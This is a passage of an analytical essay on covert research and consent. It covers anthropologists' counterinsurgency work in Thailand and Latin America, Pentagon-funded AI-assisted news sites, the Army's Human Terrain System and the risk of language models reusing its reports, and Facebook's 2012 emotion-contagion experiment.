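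The most alarming paper was a 1967 proposal by the American Institutes for Research, which received more than a million dollars from the Defense Department's research agency. Its staff planned to compare villages with and without economic, social and political programmes to learn which programmes made villages less open to insurgents. To explain how an incentive gains strength, they wrote that an offer of food for services would probably work better after "burning the crops". This was an illustration of a theory, but their client was fighting a war. They also advertised that the findings could be applied at home, to programmes for "disadvantaged sub-cultures".

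A separate organisation in Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand, was collecting data on hill tribes. Its draft card for each village had nineteen spaces, including ones for map coordinates, the names of the headman and other influential people, and the weapons on hand. Anthropologists normally protect their informants' anonymity, but a police officer could have used these cards to find people.

It is less clear what anyone had hidden. Wolf and Jorgensen acknowledged that the papers were not classified, though most anthropologists had not known about the meetings. An American aid official had told the Senate in June 1969 that about 75 per cent of his agency's effort in Thailand went to counterinsurgency. The sponsor and the purpose were therefore on the public record in Washington, but Thai villagers were in no position to read it.

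The accused anthropologists denied that any of their research was secret. Hill reports that many knew about the counterinsurgency work and had stayed close to the agencies to steer them away from harming the villages. People have long defended working inside programmes they distrust in this way, and the defence depends on whether the agencies listened. Wolf had written privately to the four people named most often, but on 2 May the ethics committee announced that anthropologists were being drawn into "the manipulation of people on a giant scale".

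The AAA's board reprimanded Wolf and Jorgensen for exceeding the committee's authority, and both resigned from it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the association's president defended the rebuke, arguing in part that the two men had used their committee titles when making public statements about the documents. Delmos Jones, the researcher they had praised anonymously as a "lone dissenter", also wrote to the Review to complain that he did not exist "in the form assigned to me".

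The board then appointed three people, led by the anthropologist Margaret Mead, to investigate. After reviewing 6,000 pages, they thought it "very likely" that American military and intelligence units had instigated secret work among the Thai people, but found no conclusive proof. They concluded that no civilian member of the association had broken the 1967 statement, and that some members of the ethics committee had treated the accused unfairly. At the 1971 annual meeting, the association's members overwhelmingly rejected the report as a whitewash.

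Mead's committee may well have been right on the narrow question, because the 1967 statement was mainly about secrecy and much of the Thai work was not secret. The village cards were dangerous whether or not anyone classified them. The members who voted the report down seem to have been angry about the purpose of the work and the harm it could do, and a rule against concealment was poorly suited to that complaint.

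### From a ban to a qualified ban

The principles the AAA had adopted in May 1971 were much stricter than the 1967 statement. Anthropologists' "paramount responsibility" was now to the people they studied. They were to disclose the aims and sponsorship of all research without being asked, and to avoid even the appearance of clandestine work. They could not give a sponsor any report that the public could not also read, or agree to secret research or debriefings. However, the principles included no penalties for violations.

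This ban did not last. By 1990, Price reports, the rules stated only that anthropologists had no obligation to report to government officials unless they had agreed to do so in their terms of employment. He dates most of the loosening to a revision in 1984. But the association's published text, as amended to November 1986, still includes the ban, so the binding rules probably changed later. In 1995 a commission recommended that the ethics committee stop judging complaints. Joe Watkins, who chaired that committee when Price was writing, told him that the association would not even investigate a member caught spying.

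Much of the pressure to loosen the rules came from industry. In the interview *The Ethics of a Code for Anthropologists* (Keller 2008), Price said that anthropologists who handled companies' proprietary data feared a ban would restrict their work. He thought a firm rule could help them bargain when an employer demanded secrecy.

The Human Terrain System revived the argument, and at the AAA's 2007 business meeting the members voted to restore the 1971 wording. The board declined to restore it word for word, because it would also have stopped archaeologists from concealing the locations of sites that looters might rob. Under the code that the American Anthropological Association (2009) adopted instead, clandestine research and deceiving people about the sponsor or goals are clear violations. Anthropologists may still restrict their results in limited circumstances, particularly to protect the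 people they study.

This was an improvement on the 1971 ban, which had treated two different practices alike. An archaeologist who keeps a burial site off the map protects it from looters for the people whose heritage it is, whereas Lothrop served his employer by withholding information from the Peruvians he questioned.

The American Anthropological Association's *Be Open and Honest Regarding Your Work*, from its 2012 ethics statement, also covers "compartmented" research, in which a third party keeps the researcher from knowing or controlling the project's overall goals, sponsors or other critical elements. It calls such work ethically problematic because researchers who do not know a project's purpose cannot honestly explain it to participants. Much contract work on software is divided in the same way. An engineer who tunes a model to write in Venezuelan Spanish may never learn which client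 wants it, or why.

### The bystander argument

Boas's remark about distrust is the core of what can be called the bystander argument, that covert research harms colleagues who never agreed to the risk. People who receive a foreign researcher usually cannot tell an honest one from a spy, so after one covert project is exposed, they have good reason to suspect the next visitor. Honest researchers then lose access to people and may be in danger. Lothrop's cover in Peru relied on his ties to Harvard and other institutions, and he acted as a contact between the US government and archaeologists working there on a Rockefeller grant. The foundation was funding twenty archaeologists across Latin America, any of whom could have come under suspicion if he had been caught.

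Most of the evidence comes from Chile. Lewis Diuguid, reporting for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in May 1966, found that Mario Planet, the head of the University of Chile's journalism school, had cancelled an opinion survey planned with an American professor after preliminary checks suggested that the public would not cooperate. The few polls that went ahead met many more refusals, especially from educated people. Kalman Silvert, an American researcher, had lost his easy access to Communists and Socialists. Chilean publications had printed allegations of espionage alongside a questionnaire that Roy Hansen, a Berkeley doctoral student, had used in the Chilean armed forces. Deputies had also denounced Dale Johnson's research as espionage, although he was one of the few American scholars who attacked Camelot in print.

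The refusals fit the argument well, because educated Chileans were also the people who had heard of Camelot. But Diuguid relied on conversations and gave no refusal rates from before and after the affair, and Hamuy's disputed survey and news of CIA activity elsewhere were feeding suspicion at the same time. Still, the government did not officially restrict research, American academics kept coming and going "in clusters", and Ambassador Dungan said the consequences had been less severe than he expected. The Chilean evidence therefore supports the claim that surveys became harder to do for about a year, but not that there was lasting damage to research. Johnson's and Hansen's experiences show that suspicion can fall on bystanders, but two cases cannot show how often it did.

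India reacted more formally. In 1968 its parliament discovered that the US Defense Department's research agency was funding a Berkeley study of the Himalayan border. The government stopped the study and decided to approve no more projects funded by the US government, although it exempted individual researchers. Another disclosure six months earlier, that the Asia Foundation had passed CIA money to research in India, had probably hardened its position. Officials thus withdrew permission from projects that had nothing to do with the border study, as Boas had predicted.

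The AAA's council had turned the same worry against Boas, reasoning that honest fieldworkers would suffer because he had made the spying public. The worry has some basis, and Price's colleagues warned him that his own research into old cases could endanger fieldworkers' lives. But the spying justifies any suspicion that exposure may set off. If nobody speaks, honest researchers face a risk they do not know about, and their hosts go on trusting people who are deceiving them.

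A more serious limitation of the bystander argument is that it is about the interests of researchers. *Research and Developing Planning*, a lecture given at Yale in February 1967, observed that it was hard to tell what loss people were mourning after Camelot, and that for some it was "access". A covert project that never leaked would not harm other researchers, but it would still deceive the people it studied. The argument is a good additional reason against secrecy, but it cannot be the main one.

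### The Special Operations Command's wish list

In 2025 the US Special Operations Command drew up a list of technology it hoped to buy within five to seven years. Biddle, who obtained the document, reports that the command wanted a contractor to supply "agentic" AI (software that pursues a task with little human instruction) or a set of language models with specialised roles. The stated purpose was "to increase the scale of influence operations". The planners complained that the internet moves too fast for military personnel to engage an audience adequately, and they wanted to influence audiences in real time.

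A spokesman, Dan Lessard, replied that the command develops all its AI under a Defense Department framework that requires human oversight and decision-making, and that its online operations comply with American law and do not target the American public. The reply may be accurate, but the command wants the software because people are too slow. If an officer has to approve each message, much of the speed is lost, and if an officer approves only the general plan, nobody has checked what the software tells a particular person.

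Lessard's assurances about compliance with American law and supervision by American officers are directed at Americans. Foreign readers would want to know whether the messages will identify the US military as their author, and Lessard's reply doesn't address this. The wish list also isn't evidence that anyone has built the system.

### La Tilde and its relatives

Pentagon-funded news sites are already using AI. La Tilde appeared in early 2026, with articles in Spanish and English for Latin American readers. In *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, Biddle (2026) found personal finance tips beside praise for the American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The site had no bylines. A detection service classified some of its articles as AI-written, and a promotional video showed a newspaper with a garbled headline. Biddle attributes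 the site to Special Operations Command South, citing an unnamed defence official. The command's spokesman replied only with the text of La Tilde's "About" page, while US Southern Command denied any connection.

A small link at the foot of La Tilde's home page leads to a notice that the site is produced by an "international media organization" that is "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". The same wording appears on Al-Fassel, in Arabic, and Pishtaz News, in Farsi. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) found no disclosure on their Instagram accounts, and on YouTube only a line in a section that viewers had to expand. Al-Fassel also published a video whose newscaster was probably artificial, since he almost never blinked.

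These sites descend from a Special Operations Command programme launched around 2008, and their makers have become vaguer about the sponsor over time. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) distinguishes three generations. The earliest sites openly acknowledged US military sponsorship, their successors named US Central Command, usually on an "About" page, and the newest, launched from 2023, mention only the government's budget. DiResta confirmed seven sites in the newest group and found that General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the original programme, was advertising all of them on Google. She notes that this does not establish which command directs them.

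In 2022 DiResta and her colleagues exposed the intermediate generation, fake accounts that promoted pro-American stories, some of them linking to Central Command's sites. The Pentagon reportedly ordered a review of its secret online campaigns, out of concern that such methods damaged American credibility even when the information was true. The newer sites appear to have replaced fake followers with advertising, so the people who respond to their posts are mostly real.

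### Does a link at the foot of the page count?

Arguably it does. Anyone who looks can find the sponsor, and newspaper readers do not expect the owner's name beside every article. The content is also often accurate. DiResta examined 42 articles from Entorno Diario, a site in the same group aimed at Latin America, and found only one major factual error.

Roy Revie, a doctoral student who studied the earlier sites in 2015, argued that they were still deceptive. Few readers look up who funds a news site, and he thought the design let the Pentagon claim transparency while leaving readers to discover the truth. DiResta's findings support him. Posts from the newer sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views, apparently largely because someone paid to promote them. Of the users whose replies she found, only one correctly identified American government funding, though many sensed that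 something was wrong. One asked who was paying to advertise a post, and another asked X's chatbot, Grok, three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". In the replies she reviewed, Grok checked particular claims but never identified the sponsor.

These replies come from people who chose to comment, so they cannot show what silent readers knew. Still, if even suspicious readers did not find the sponsor, casual ones probably did not either. The wrong guesses also extend the bystander argument, because readers who know they are being manipulated, but not by whom, may blame the wrong party and stop trusting an honest local news site along with the false ones. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

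The Belmont Report treats information and comprehension as separate parts of consent, a useful distinction here even though a news reader is not a research subject. A footer link provides information but doesn't make it likely that readers will understand who is speaking. Most people see these stories on social media, where there is often no link to click. The phrase "international media organization" is also misleading, because it suggests a broadcaster rather than a military command.

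The sites are therefore partly covert by the definition used here, although the military classifies such sites as overt. The intervention is visible, since anybody can see the articles, but the sponsor and purpose are hidden from most of the people affected. The hidden purpose matters because a selection of accurate facts can still mislead. About 70 per cent of the Entorno Diario articles that DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to portray its role in Latin America favourably. One linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delays in building a hospital. The murder and the delays were both real, but they did not support the connection.

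The Pentagon could provide better disclosure by naming the responsible command in each account's profile and on every advertisement. YouTube already places a notice on Al Jazeera English's videos that Qatar's government funds the channel. Disclosure would be technically easy, so the remaining question is whether the Pentagon has a good reason to stay hidden.

### The security case for concealment

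The strongest reason for secrecy is that people judge messages by their source. An Iranian soldier may dismiss an accurate report if it carries Central Command's name, and in some countries a visible American label could put local contributors at risk. DiResta accepts that some of the untraceable writers may need pseudonyms for their safety. Rival governments hide their sponsorship, so a government that always labelled its messages would be at a disadvantage. These reasons are stronger in wartime. By Price's estimate, about half of America's anthropologists contributed to the effort against the Axis powers, though few used fieldwork as a false cover.

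If readers would judge a message differently on learning who sent it, as defenders of concealment argue, then the sender's identity is part of what they need to judge it well. Concealment withholds it because it would affect their decision. This might be acceptable against an enemy's army, whose officers expect deception. It is much harder to justify against civilians in Colombia or Egypt, who have done nothing to lose their claim to know who is addressing them.

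The need to protect writers justifies much less secrecy than the sites practise, because an editor can give a writer a pseudonym and still name the government that pays. Hiding the sponsor can even endanger people. Al-Fassel quoted Umud Shokri, an energy analyst, who told The Intercept that he had never given Al-Fassel an interview and had not known of its link to the US government. An analyst with family in Iran might have good reason to worry about being quoted on such a site.

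Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The FBI grew suspicious of Lothrop's main informant in Peru and sent him to cover a made-up anti-Jewish rally, on which he filed a full report. Lothrop refused to believe that the man was lying and resigned. Almost nobody outside the Bureau could have questioned the informant's reports the way other researchers can question a published study. Covert propaganda has a similar weakness, because its makers do not have to answer for it under their own names. According to Reason (2025), the US military has spread rumours that Iranian doctors stole organs and that Chinese vaccines contained pork.

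Rivals can benefit when concealment fails. Two days after Biddle's article on La Tilde, teleSUR, a broadcaster backed by the Venezuelan government, ran the story as *Pentágono promueve web y contenido con IA para impulsar intervenciones* (Villar, 2026). If the site had been openly American, teleSUR would have had much less to expose.

A government can hide its ties to real commentators without using a fake news site or AI. Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had quietly given government roles to several conservative commentators, who kept defending the defence secretary online without disclosing those roles. They post openly, mostly under their own names, and only their connection to the Pentagon is hidden. Their readers include Americans, so the assurance that influence operations target only foreigners offers little protection here.

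Advocates of secrecy could still defend a particular operation despite these drawbacks, but they would need to make their case to someone. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that the news sites continue with little scrutiny because their cost is a "rounding error" in the defence budget. Software agents would make such operations even cheaper.

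## Consent and harm in a war zone: the Human Terrain System

The Pentagon's news sites hide their military sponsor from civilian readers, but people who met a Human Terrain Team in Iraq or Afghanistan could usually see which army it served, because its members arrived with American or allied soldiers. Critics of the teams objected that people facing an armed patrol could not easily refuse to talk, and that their answers might help the Army choose whom to attack.

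### How a team worked

The Army started the programme while roadside bombs were killing its soldiers in Iraq. In *The Human Terrain System*, a 2015 Army War College study, Sims traces the programme partly to these attacks, because commanders knew little about the social networks behind them. Its first leaders were Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist, and Steve Fondacaro, a former Army officer. The first team joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost province, Afghanistan. Sims dates this to 7 February 2007, though some accounts put it in late 2006.

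A typical team had about five members. A retired or reserve officer usually led it, and the others were civilian social scientists, research analysts and a data manager. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command oversaw the teams' training in Kansas, but in the field the teams worked for the brigade commander, so the people who had designed the programme had little say in how a commander used it.

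Pierce and Kerr (2012), in *The Human Terrain System in Northeast Baghdad*, describe the team they served on in 2008. Its members went out with combat patrols, civil affairs units and psychological operations units, or stayed on base and questioned soldiers who had been out. They also drew on a task force that hired Iraqis to survey people in the street. Their main job was to find out who had influence in the area and arrange meetings with those people: district councillors, local officials, police and army officers, and tribal sheikhs. After a bomb killed the State Department's adviser on local government, nobody replaced him and the team took on his work, so it was advising Iraqi politicians while also reporting on them.

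Other teams asked more ordinary questions. Some compiled village profiles. In *Social Science*, a story from the military's own news service, DVIDS, a team in southern Iraq said it talked to "the average Joe".

Each week, Pierce and Kerr's team wrote up its findings in as many as two dozen classified summaries, which supplied 80 per cent of the brigade's reports on civil engagement. The programme also had its own software, Map-HT, to store and tag what teams collected. According to Defense Update's *Information Systems Help Warfighters Grasp the Human Terrain*, the contractor BAE Systems built it with the Army's tactical reporting system and with data services from the Army's main intelligence network. The shared software would have made it easy to mix the data, though it does not prove that anyone did.

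### Growth and casualties

The original plan was for five teams over two years. Commanders in Iraq asked for many more during the troop surge of 2007, and the budget rose from $20.4 million in 2006 to $135 million in the 2012 fiscal year. By December 2009 the programme had 417 staff, 49 of them with doctorates, and 27 teams, according to Circling the Lion's Den (2009), a blog that summarised the anthropologists' second inquiry. It had more than 500 staff at its peak in 2010. CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015) reported that much of the $726 million total went to two contractors, BAE Systems and CGI Federal.

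Recruiters could not keep up with demand. Ryan Evans, who served on a team in Helmand province in 2010 and 2011, wrote in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System* (2015) that he was hired after two ten-minute telephone interviews and that, as far as he knew, nobody contacted his references. He estimated that the five and a half months of training contained about two weeks of useful instruction. Until at least late 2010, trainees got no practical preparation for combat, although many would carry weapons.

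Three social scientists died: Michael Bhatia and Paula Loyd after attacks in Afghanistan, and Nicole Suveges in the Sadr City bombing that also killed the State Department adviser. Prosecutors charged another team member with murder for shooting an Afghan man in revenge for an attack on a colleague, according to ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010). That shooting is the clearest documented case of a team member harming an Afghan, though it did not involve research data.

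### The five grounds of 2007

Only six teams were in the field when the Executive Board of the American Anthropological Association condemned the programme on 31 October 2007. It acknowledged that its commission on security work had not systematically studied the teams. The board relied on public information and comments from the commission's members, so most of its objections concerned the programme's likely effects.

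The first complaint was that anthropologists working as military contractors in a war could not always distinguish themselves from soldiers, and so could not always tell people who they were and what they were doing. This also bears on consent, since a villager who takes a researcher for a soldier does not know that research is going on. What is known about the teams supports the complaint. González, in *A Phoenix Rising*, reported that some social scientists wore combat fatigues and carried weapons, and Evans wore a pistol on most missions.

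The board then turned to divided loyalty, a form of role confusion. Team members had duties to their units that could conflict with their duty not to harm the people they studied. In Baghdad the two duties were often compatible. For example, Pierce and Kerr's team arranged six dinners during Ramadan that brought together Iraqi leaders and American officers, which both sides had reason to want. But if the duties had conflicted, the commander would have had the advantage, because the team depended on his soldiers for transport and protection.

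The next two grounds, coerced consent and the use of people's answers to select targets, directly concern consent and harm, and both need a fuller test.

Finally, the board made Boas's bystander argument. It feared that other anthropologists and the people they studied could be harmed if foreigners came to link the discipline with American military operations. This is mainly a claim about harm to the profession, and the board offered no example. Researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses found in 2010 that the programme employed very few anthropologists, so the profession may have borne a risk for work that few of its members were doing. Evans blames the programme's leaders, who he thinks should never have called it anthropology.

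Defenders suspected that critics were really objecting to the war. CNAS's *Anthro vs. the Army* (2007), a comment by a Washington think tank, made this charge within days, and the board had given it some support by describing the Iraq war as widely recognised as a denial of human rights. The commission was more careful. In the American Anthropological Association's *Final Report* (2007), dated four days after the board's statement, it wrote that judgements about ethical work with the military must not depend on approval of a particular war. It neither opposed such work in general nor encouraged it.

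Opposition to the war probably explains much of the anger, but four of the five grounds for objecting would apply even in a war that every anthropologist supported. A villager questioned by armed strangers is no freer to refuse because the war is just. Only the fear for other anthropologists depends much on what foreigners think of American power.

### What the 2009 commission added

The association's commission then spent a year studying the programme and interviewed dozens of people who had worked or trained in it. It found that the programme was trying to do research, supply data, serve as a source of intelligence and perform a tactical function in counterinsurgency, all at once, and called these goals potentially irreconcilable. Transcend Media Service's *When Scholars Join the Slaughter* (2010) reprints this finding, which turned the board's worry about divided loyalty into a criticism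 of the programme's design, since an individual's good character could not fix the job if its goals conflicted.

They also found a "significant likelihood" that military intelligence would use the data in some way, intentionally or not, and noted that the programme sat within a Defense Department intelligence organisation. They concluded that the work could "no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology" because of a combination of features: military missions determined the research, nobody outside reviewed it, and the teams collected data for counterinsurgency, in a war where people might feel coerced. The lack of outside review was a new objection. Fondacaro answered that the programme followed Defense Department guidance on research with human subjects.

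The commission had much better evidence than the board, but its verdict was about what may count as anthropology. Evans accepts half of that verdict. He says the teams never had the time or opportunity for proper ethnography, the long immersion in a community that anthropologists practise, and that the programme was "absolutely an intelligence program" whose leaders should have said so. That answers the professional complaint, but it does not protect the Afghans being questioned.

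### Can a person questioned by an armed patrol refuse?

A family visited by an armed patrol cannot know whether refusing will have consequences. The soldiers may intend no harm, but they can search the house or detain someone, and the family may have seen them do this to neighbours. Robert Albro, the commission's chair, thought that carrying a weapon while asking questions made a social scientist's other obligations "sort of impossible" to meet.

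Some evidence points the other way. In the spring of 2011 Evans was with a British patrol that walked through a wheat field in Helmand to avoid bombs on the footpaths. As Sims recounts it, a man sitting nearby shouted that the British had asked farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppy and were now trampling it. He was not too frightened to speak, but complaining to soldiers is different from declining to answer their questions, and one man's outburst is little evidence of how his neighbours felt. The reporter for DVIDS answered the association by noting that a mission in southern Iraq had produced no proof of threats. That is weak evidence as well, since people who felt pressed to talk would be unlikely to say so to the Army's own news service.

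The pressure on local leaders was less obvious. Pierce and Kerr's brigade released some captured insurgents into the custody of their tribes' sheikhs to increase the sheikhs' influence. A sheikh who hoped to bring a cousin home had a strong reason to attend the Americans' meetings. The councillors depended on the Americans too. Pierce and Kerr describe the councils as "pseudo-elected" bodies that the coalition had created, so they were also poorly placed to consent on the community's behalf.

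To consent, people need to be able to refuse and to understand what the questions are for. Sims found that trainees bound for Helmand learned some Dari, although the people there speak Pashto, so an interpreter had to explain the purpose of the visit. According to Evans, the Army rejected most of the Iraqi-American and Afghan-American trainees when it moved staff from contracts to government jobs. Because the Baghdad team classified its summaries, even an Iraqi who had been told the purpose truthfully could not check what happened to the answers.

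The consent argument therefore refutes the claim that this was ordinary research, but it is less clear that it shows the questioning itself was wrong. Soldiers on patrol question civilians constantly, and nobody expects them to obtain informed consent. If the social scientists had stayed at home, the same patrol would have questioned the same families less skilfully. An occupying army's right to question people must rest on something other than their consent, perhaps its duty to keep them safe, and that duty would require protecting those who answer.

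### From a village profile to a list of targets

Fondacaro said his staff did not help with targeting, had no training for it, and aimed to treat the disease of insurgency instead of its symptoms. Some team members said they controlled what they passed on. Kathleen Reedy, who worked for the programme, told an audience in Alaska that she kept strict ethical limits on what she gave the soldiers.

Some teams appear to have faced the danger the board described and held to those limits. Davies (2013), in *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams*, reports that some commanders demanded help finding people to attack and that their teams refused. Davies, who co-wrote a National Defense University study of the programme, also says that a small minority of commanders valued cultural knowledge only because they thought it would improve targeting.

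Refusing a commander's request doesn't stop the brigade from using a report already in its files. The Baghdad team's summaries identified influential people so that the Americans could work with them, but an intelligence officer could use the same summaries to decide whom to watch or arrest. Evans's team sat with the intelligence staff. The programme's leaders called its data open and unclassified, but its deputy director, James Greer, acknowledged that a brigade's planning was classified. Outsiders therefore couldn't trace information from an interview to an operation.

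Anthropologists also had in mind the precedent of CORDS, the American pacification effort in Vietnam. A 2006 article in an Army journal had presented the Human Terrain System as "a CORDS for the 21st Century". CORDS included Phoenix, a campaign to identify and then capture or kill members of the Viet Cong's underground organisation.

There seems to be no publicly documented case from Iraq or Afghanistan in which soldiers killed or detained a particular person because of a Human Terrain Team's report. If the teams had routinely supplied targets, it would probably have come out, because hundreds of people worked for the programme, many of them left angry, and journalists investigated its failings for years. Occasional use is still possible, since an intelligence file usually combines several sources and an analyst could have taken a name from a cultural report without telling the person who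 wrote it.

The programme's first manager complained to Sims that critics had set an impossible standard. The programme would have had to show that nobody could ever use anything it produced to target individuals, he said, and most major works of anthropology would fail that test. He was right that the standard was impossible, but a published ethnography usually appears years after the fieldwork, with invented names for people and often for places. A weekly report to a brigade contains current information about identifiable people and goes to readers who can act on it the same night.

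It would be fairer to judge the programme by what it did to make misuse difficult. Managers could have kept names out of the shared database, restricted who could open interview notes, and recorded each time somebody did. The Online Ethics Center's *Social Scientists and the Human Terrain System (HTS) Project* lists the lack of an administrative process for protecting participants or their data among the criticisms of the programme. In *HTS Director’s Message*, published in the Army intelligence bulletin MIPB, the programme's director reported that it had introduced ethical certification since July 2010. By then teams had been collecting information for more than three years.

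### Did better understanding save lives?

McFate had argued since 2005 that American forces fell short because they misunderstood their adversaries' cultures. Supporters' main defence of the programme was that better understanding would reduce both American and civilian deaths. If true, this would be a serious answer to the association, because a family might reasonably accept an intrusive interview if it made a mistaken raid less likely.

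Some examples are persuasive. Davies describes a team member who traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended and convinced the soldiers to stop interfering with the system. Another discovered that the Army's purchases for a base had pushed up local prices so far that residents thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Fondacaro described a Sunni community in Iraq that felt shut out of a provincial election because most polling stations were in Shia areas. Bomb attacks were increasing when the team suggested free buses, and the election passed without violence. No one can tell whether the buses prevented attacks, but the team had identified a real grievance.

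Four groups of researchers evaluated the programme, and their results look favourable at first. Faculty from West Point went to Iraq in 2008. The Center for Naval Analyses reported in 2010 on an assessment ordered by Congress that also examined staffing. The Institute for Defense Analyses studied teams in Afghanistan in 2011, and Davies and colleagues at the National Defense University published the largest review of commanders' views in 2013. Davies reports that in all four studies most commanders valued their teams.

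All four sets of findings relied on commanders' opinions. A commander can judge whether a team's advice was useful to the brigade, but not how many people would have died without it or whether Afghans welcomed the team's visits. Some samples were small (Sims mentions one of nine commanders), and commanders tended to be less critical than team members. The West Point researchers did better than most by also interviewing commanders who had no team. Comparing civilian deaths in similar districts with and without teams would have tested McFate's claim more directly, but this would have been hard to do during a war, especially once most brigades had a team. González had complained early on that no verifiable data showed the teams had saved a single life, and the evaluations did not supply such data.

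Military critics doubted the programme on other grounds. Ben Connable, a Marine intelligence officer, argued in *All our eggs in a broken basket* (2009) that it was undermining the forces' own cultural training, and he dismissed the use of outside academics as a costly quick fix. Fondacaro replied that an army can train medics, but they don't replace physicians. His reply is weakened by the programme's failure to reliably hire experts comparable to physicians. Colonel Gian Gentile called the teams ineffective and questioned whether their members knew Iraq or Afghanistan well enough. Davies answered that some of the most useful members had no background in either country, but he conceded that other teams suffered from unqualified staff and bad leaders. Sims estimates that about five teams worked for every one that failed.

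Connable's remedy of using trained Marines would have ended the anthropologists' dispute but would not have helped the local people they were worried about. The Marines would still have been armed, asked the same questions, and given the answers to the same intelligence staff.

### Why the Army closed it

The anthropologists' protest did not stop the programme, and its budget kept growing for five years after the board condemned it. The protest may have discouraged some scholars from joining, although Evans says the teams' mixture of disciplines was not mainly a result of the boycott.

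Funding explains more of the programme's end. In August 2009 its managers expected to need between $93 million and $133 million a year from the Pentagon's special fund for the wars, and only about $18 million to $20 million a year from the Army's regular budget. The larger sum depended on requests from commanders in the field, so it ran out as the brigades came home. Automatic federal spending cuts in 2013 reduced funding for the remaining teams. The Army closed the programme on 30 September 2014 but kept a small successor office.

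The Army's explanation that troops no longer needed the teams fits this timing but is incomplete. The programme's managers had been planning peacetime missions for every regional command, and a proposal for a team in the Pacific was awaiting approval from Congress. Davies and his colleagues had recommended moving the programme to the Army's Special Operations Command. By 2014, however, the programme had few defenders to argue for these plans. NDU Press (2017), the National Defense University's publisher, says that criticism from *USA Today*, an independent journalist, anthropologists and some officers hastened its end. Much of that criticism concerned fraud, sexual harassment and waste. The withdrawal seems to have been the main cause, and the programme's poor reputation made it easy not to look for another use for it. Neither cause involved a decision that the anthropologists were right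 about consent or harm.

### When software reads the reports

The Army's failure to control reuse would matter more today because software can now read the reports. The Baghdad team's reports were mostly text, and a brigade staff that received two dozen new ones each week had little time to go back through the previous year's. This gave the people described in them some accidental protection. A language model can search several years of reports to answer a single question and compare every mention of a family, shop or road.

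A member of a Human Terrain Team mapped a network of irrigation workers so that soldiers would leave it alone. Without any new interviews, someone with access to the same notes could ask a model which of the workers travelled most widely, or which had relatives in a village where a bomb had gone off. A farmer who had willingly explained how water reached his fields would then have helped to answer a question he was never asked. Removing names helps less than it used to, because a model can connect a report that describes a man as the schoolteacher with a brother in the police to another that gives the brother's name.

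Fondacaro's assurance that his staff had no training in targeting made some sense for people, but it does not apply to a general-purpose model, which can summarise farmers' complaints for one officer and rank suspects for another. Davies describes social scientists refusing commanders' requests, but a model will refuse such requests only if someone has trained or configured it to, and the unit operating it may be able to change that configuration. A wrong inference is also harder to catch when the person who did the interview, and knows that the schoolteacher hates his brother, is no longer involved.

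Software could also have helped the people described in the reports. A model that compared purchasing records with complaints about prices might have found the inflation around the base much sooner. A system that logged every question put to it would have shown who used an interview and for what, which would have done much to settle whether anyone used the teams' work to choose targets. The log would protect villagers only if someone outside the brigade could read it.

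## Consent on a platform: Facebook's emotion experiment

The 689,003 people in Facebook's emotion experiment knew nothing about it until newspapers covered it more than two years later, and even then they could not find out whether they had taken part. An Afghan farmer who met a Human Terrain Team at least knew that someone was asking him questions. Unlike the farmer, the Facebook users had no soldiers nearby and could have closed their accounts. The researchers held that the users had consented by signing up.

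### How the experiment worked

Most people's friends post more than they can read, so Facebook used ranking software to choose what appeared in the News Feed, and it continually tested changes to that software. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, designed one such test with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to study emotional contagion, the tendency to catch other people's feelings. Some researchers had suggested that friends' happy posts online have the opposite effect and make readers miserable by comparison.

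From 11 to 18 January 2012, a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) sorted posts by their vocabulary. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Kramer and colleagues ran two experiments at the same time, one that hid positive posts and one that hid negative posts. Each post of the chosen kind had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being hidden from a given view of the feed, depending on the user's ID number. A hidden post might reappear the next time the person loaded the feed, and it stayed on the friend's own page throughout. The only selection condition the researchers reported was using Facebook in English.

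Hiding posts might change how people write regardless of what the posts contain, so each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiments needed separate control groups because 46.8 per cent of posts contained positive words and only 22.4 per cent contained negative ones. At the 10 per cent setting, people who lost positive posts were compared with people who lost 4.68 per cent of all posts at random, and people who lost negative posts were compared with people who lost 2.24 per cent.

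Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *All the world's a laboratory*, a critical commentary written as the story broke, repeated the defence that Facebook hid only a very small share of posts. That is true of the lowest setting, but at the highest, a person in the first experiment would have lost about 42 per cent of the feed on each view. Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the researchers never published the average, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the feed a typical participant lost.

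### The size of the effects

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week. Together they wrote more than three million posts containing 122 million words. The table compares each treated group with its own control. Cohen's *d* is the size of a difference relative to the normal variation between people, and psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small.

| Posts hidden | Positive words, as a share of all words | Negative words, as a share of all words | Total words written |
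|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) | 96.7% of normal |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) | 99.7% of normal |

The figure of 0.001 is probably a misprint. The test statistic and sample size reported with it imply about 0.01, and the same calculation reproduces the other three values. The significance level for the rise in positive words also looks wrong. The paper reports it as below 0.003, but the test statistic implies about 0.03. The two main effects are secure, but the evidence for the two cross effects, in which hiding one emotion increased the other, is weaker than it looks.

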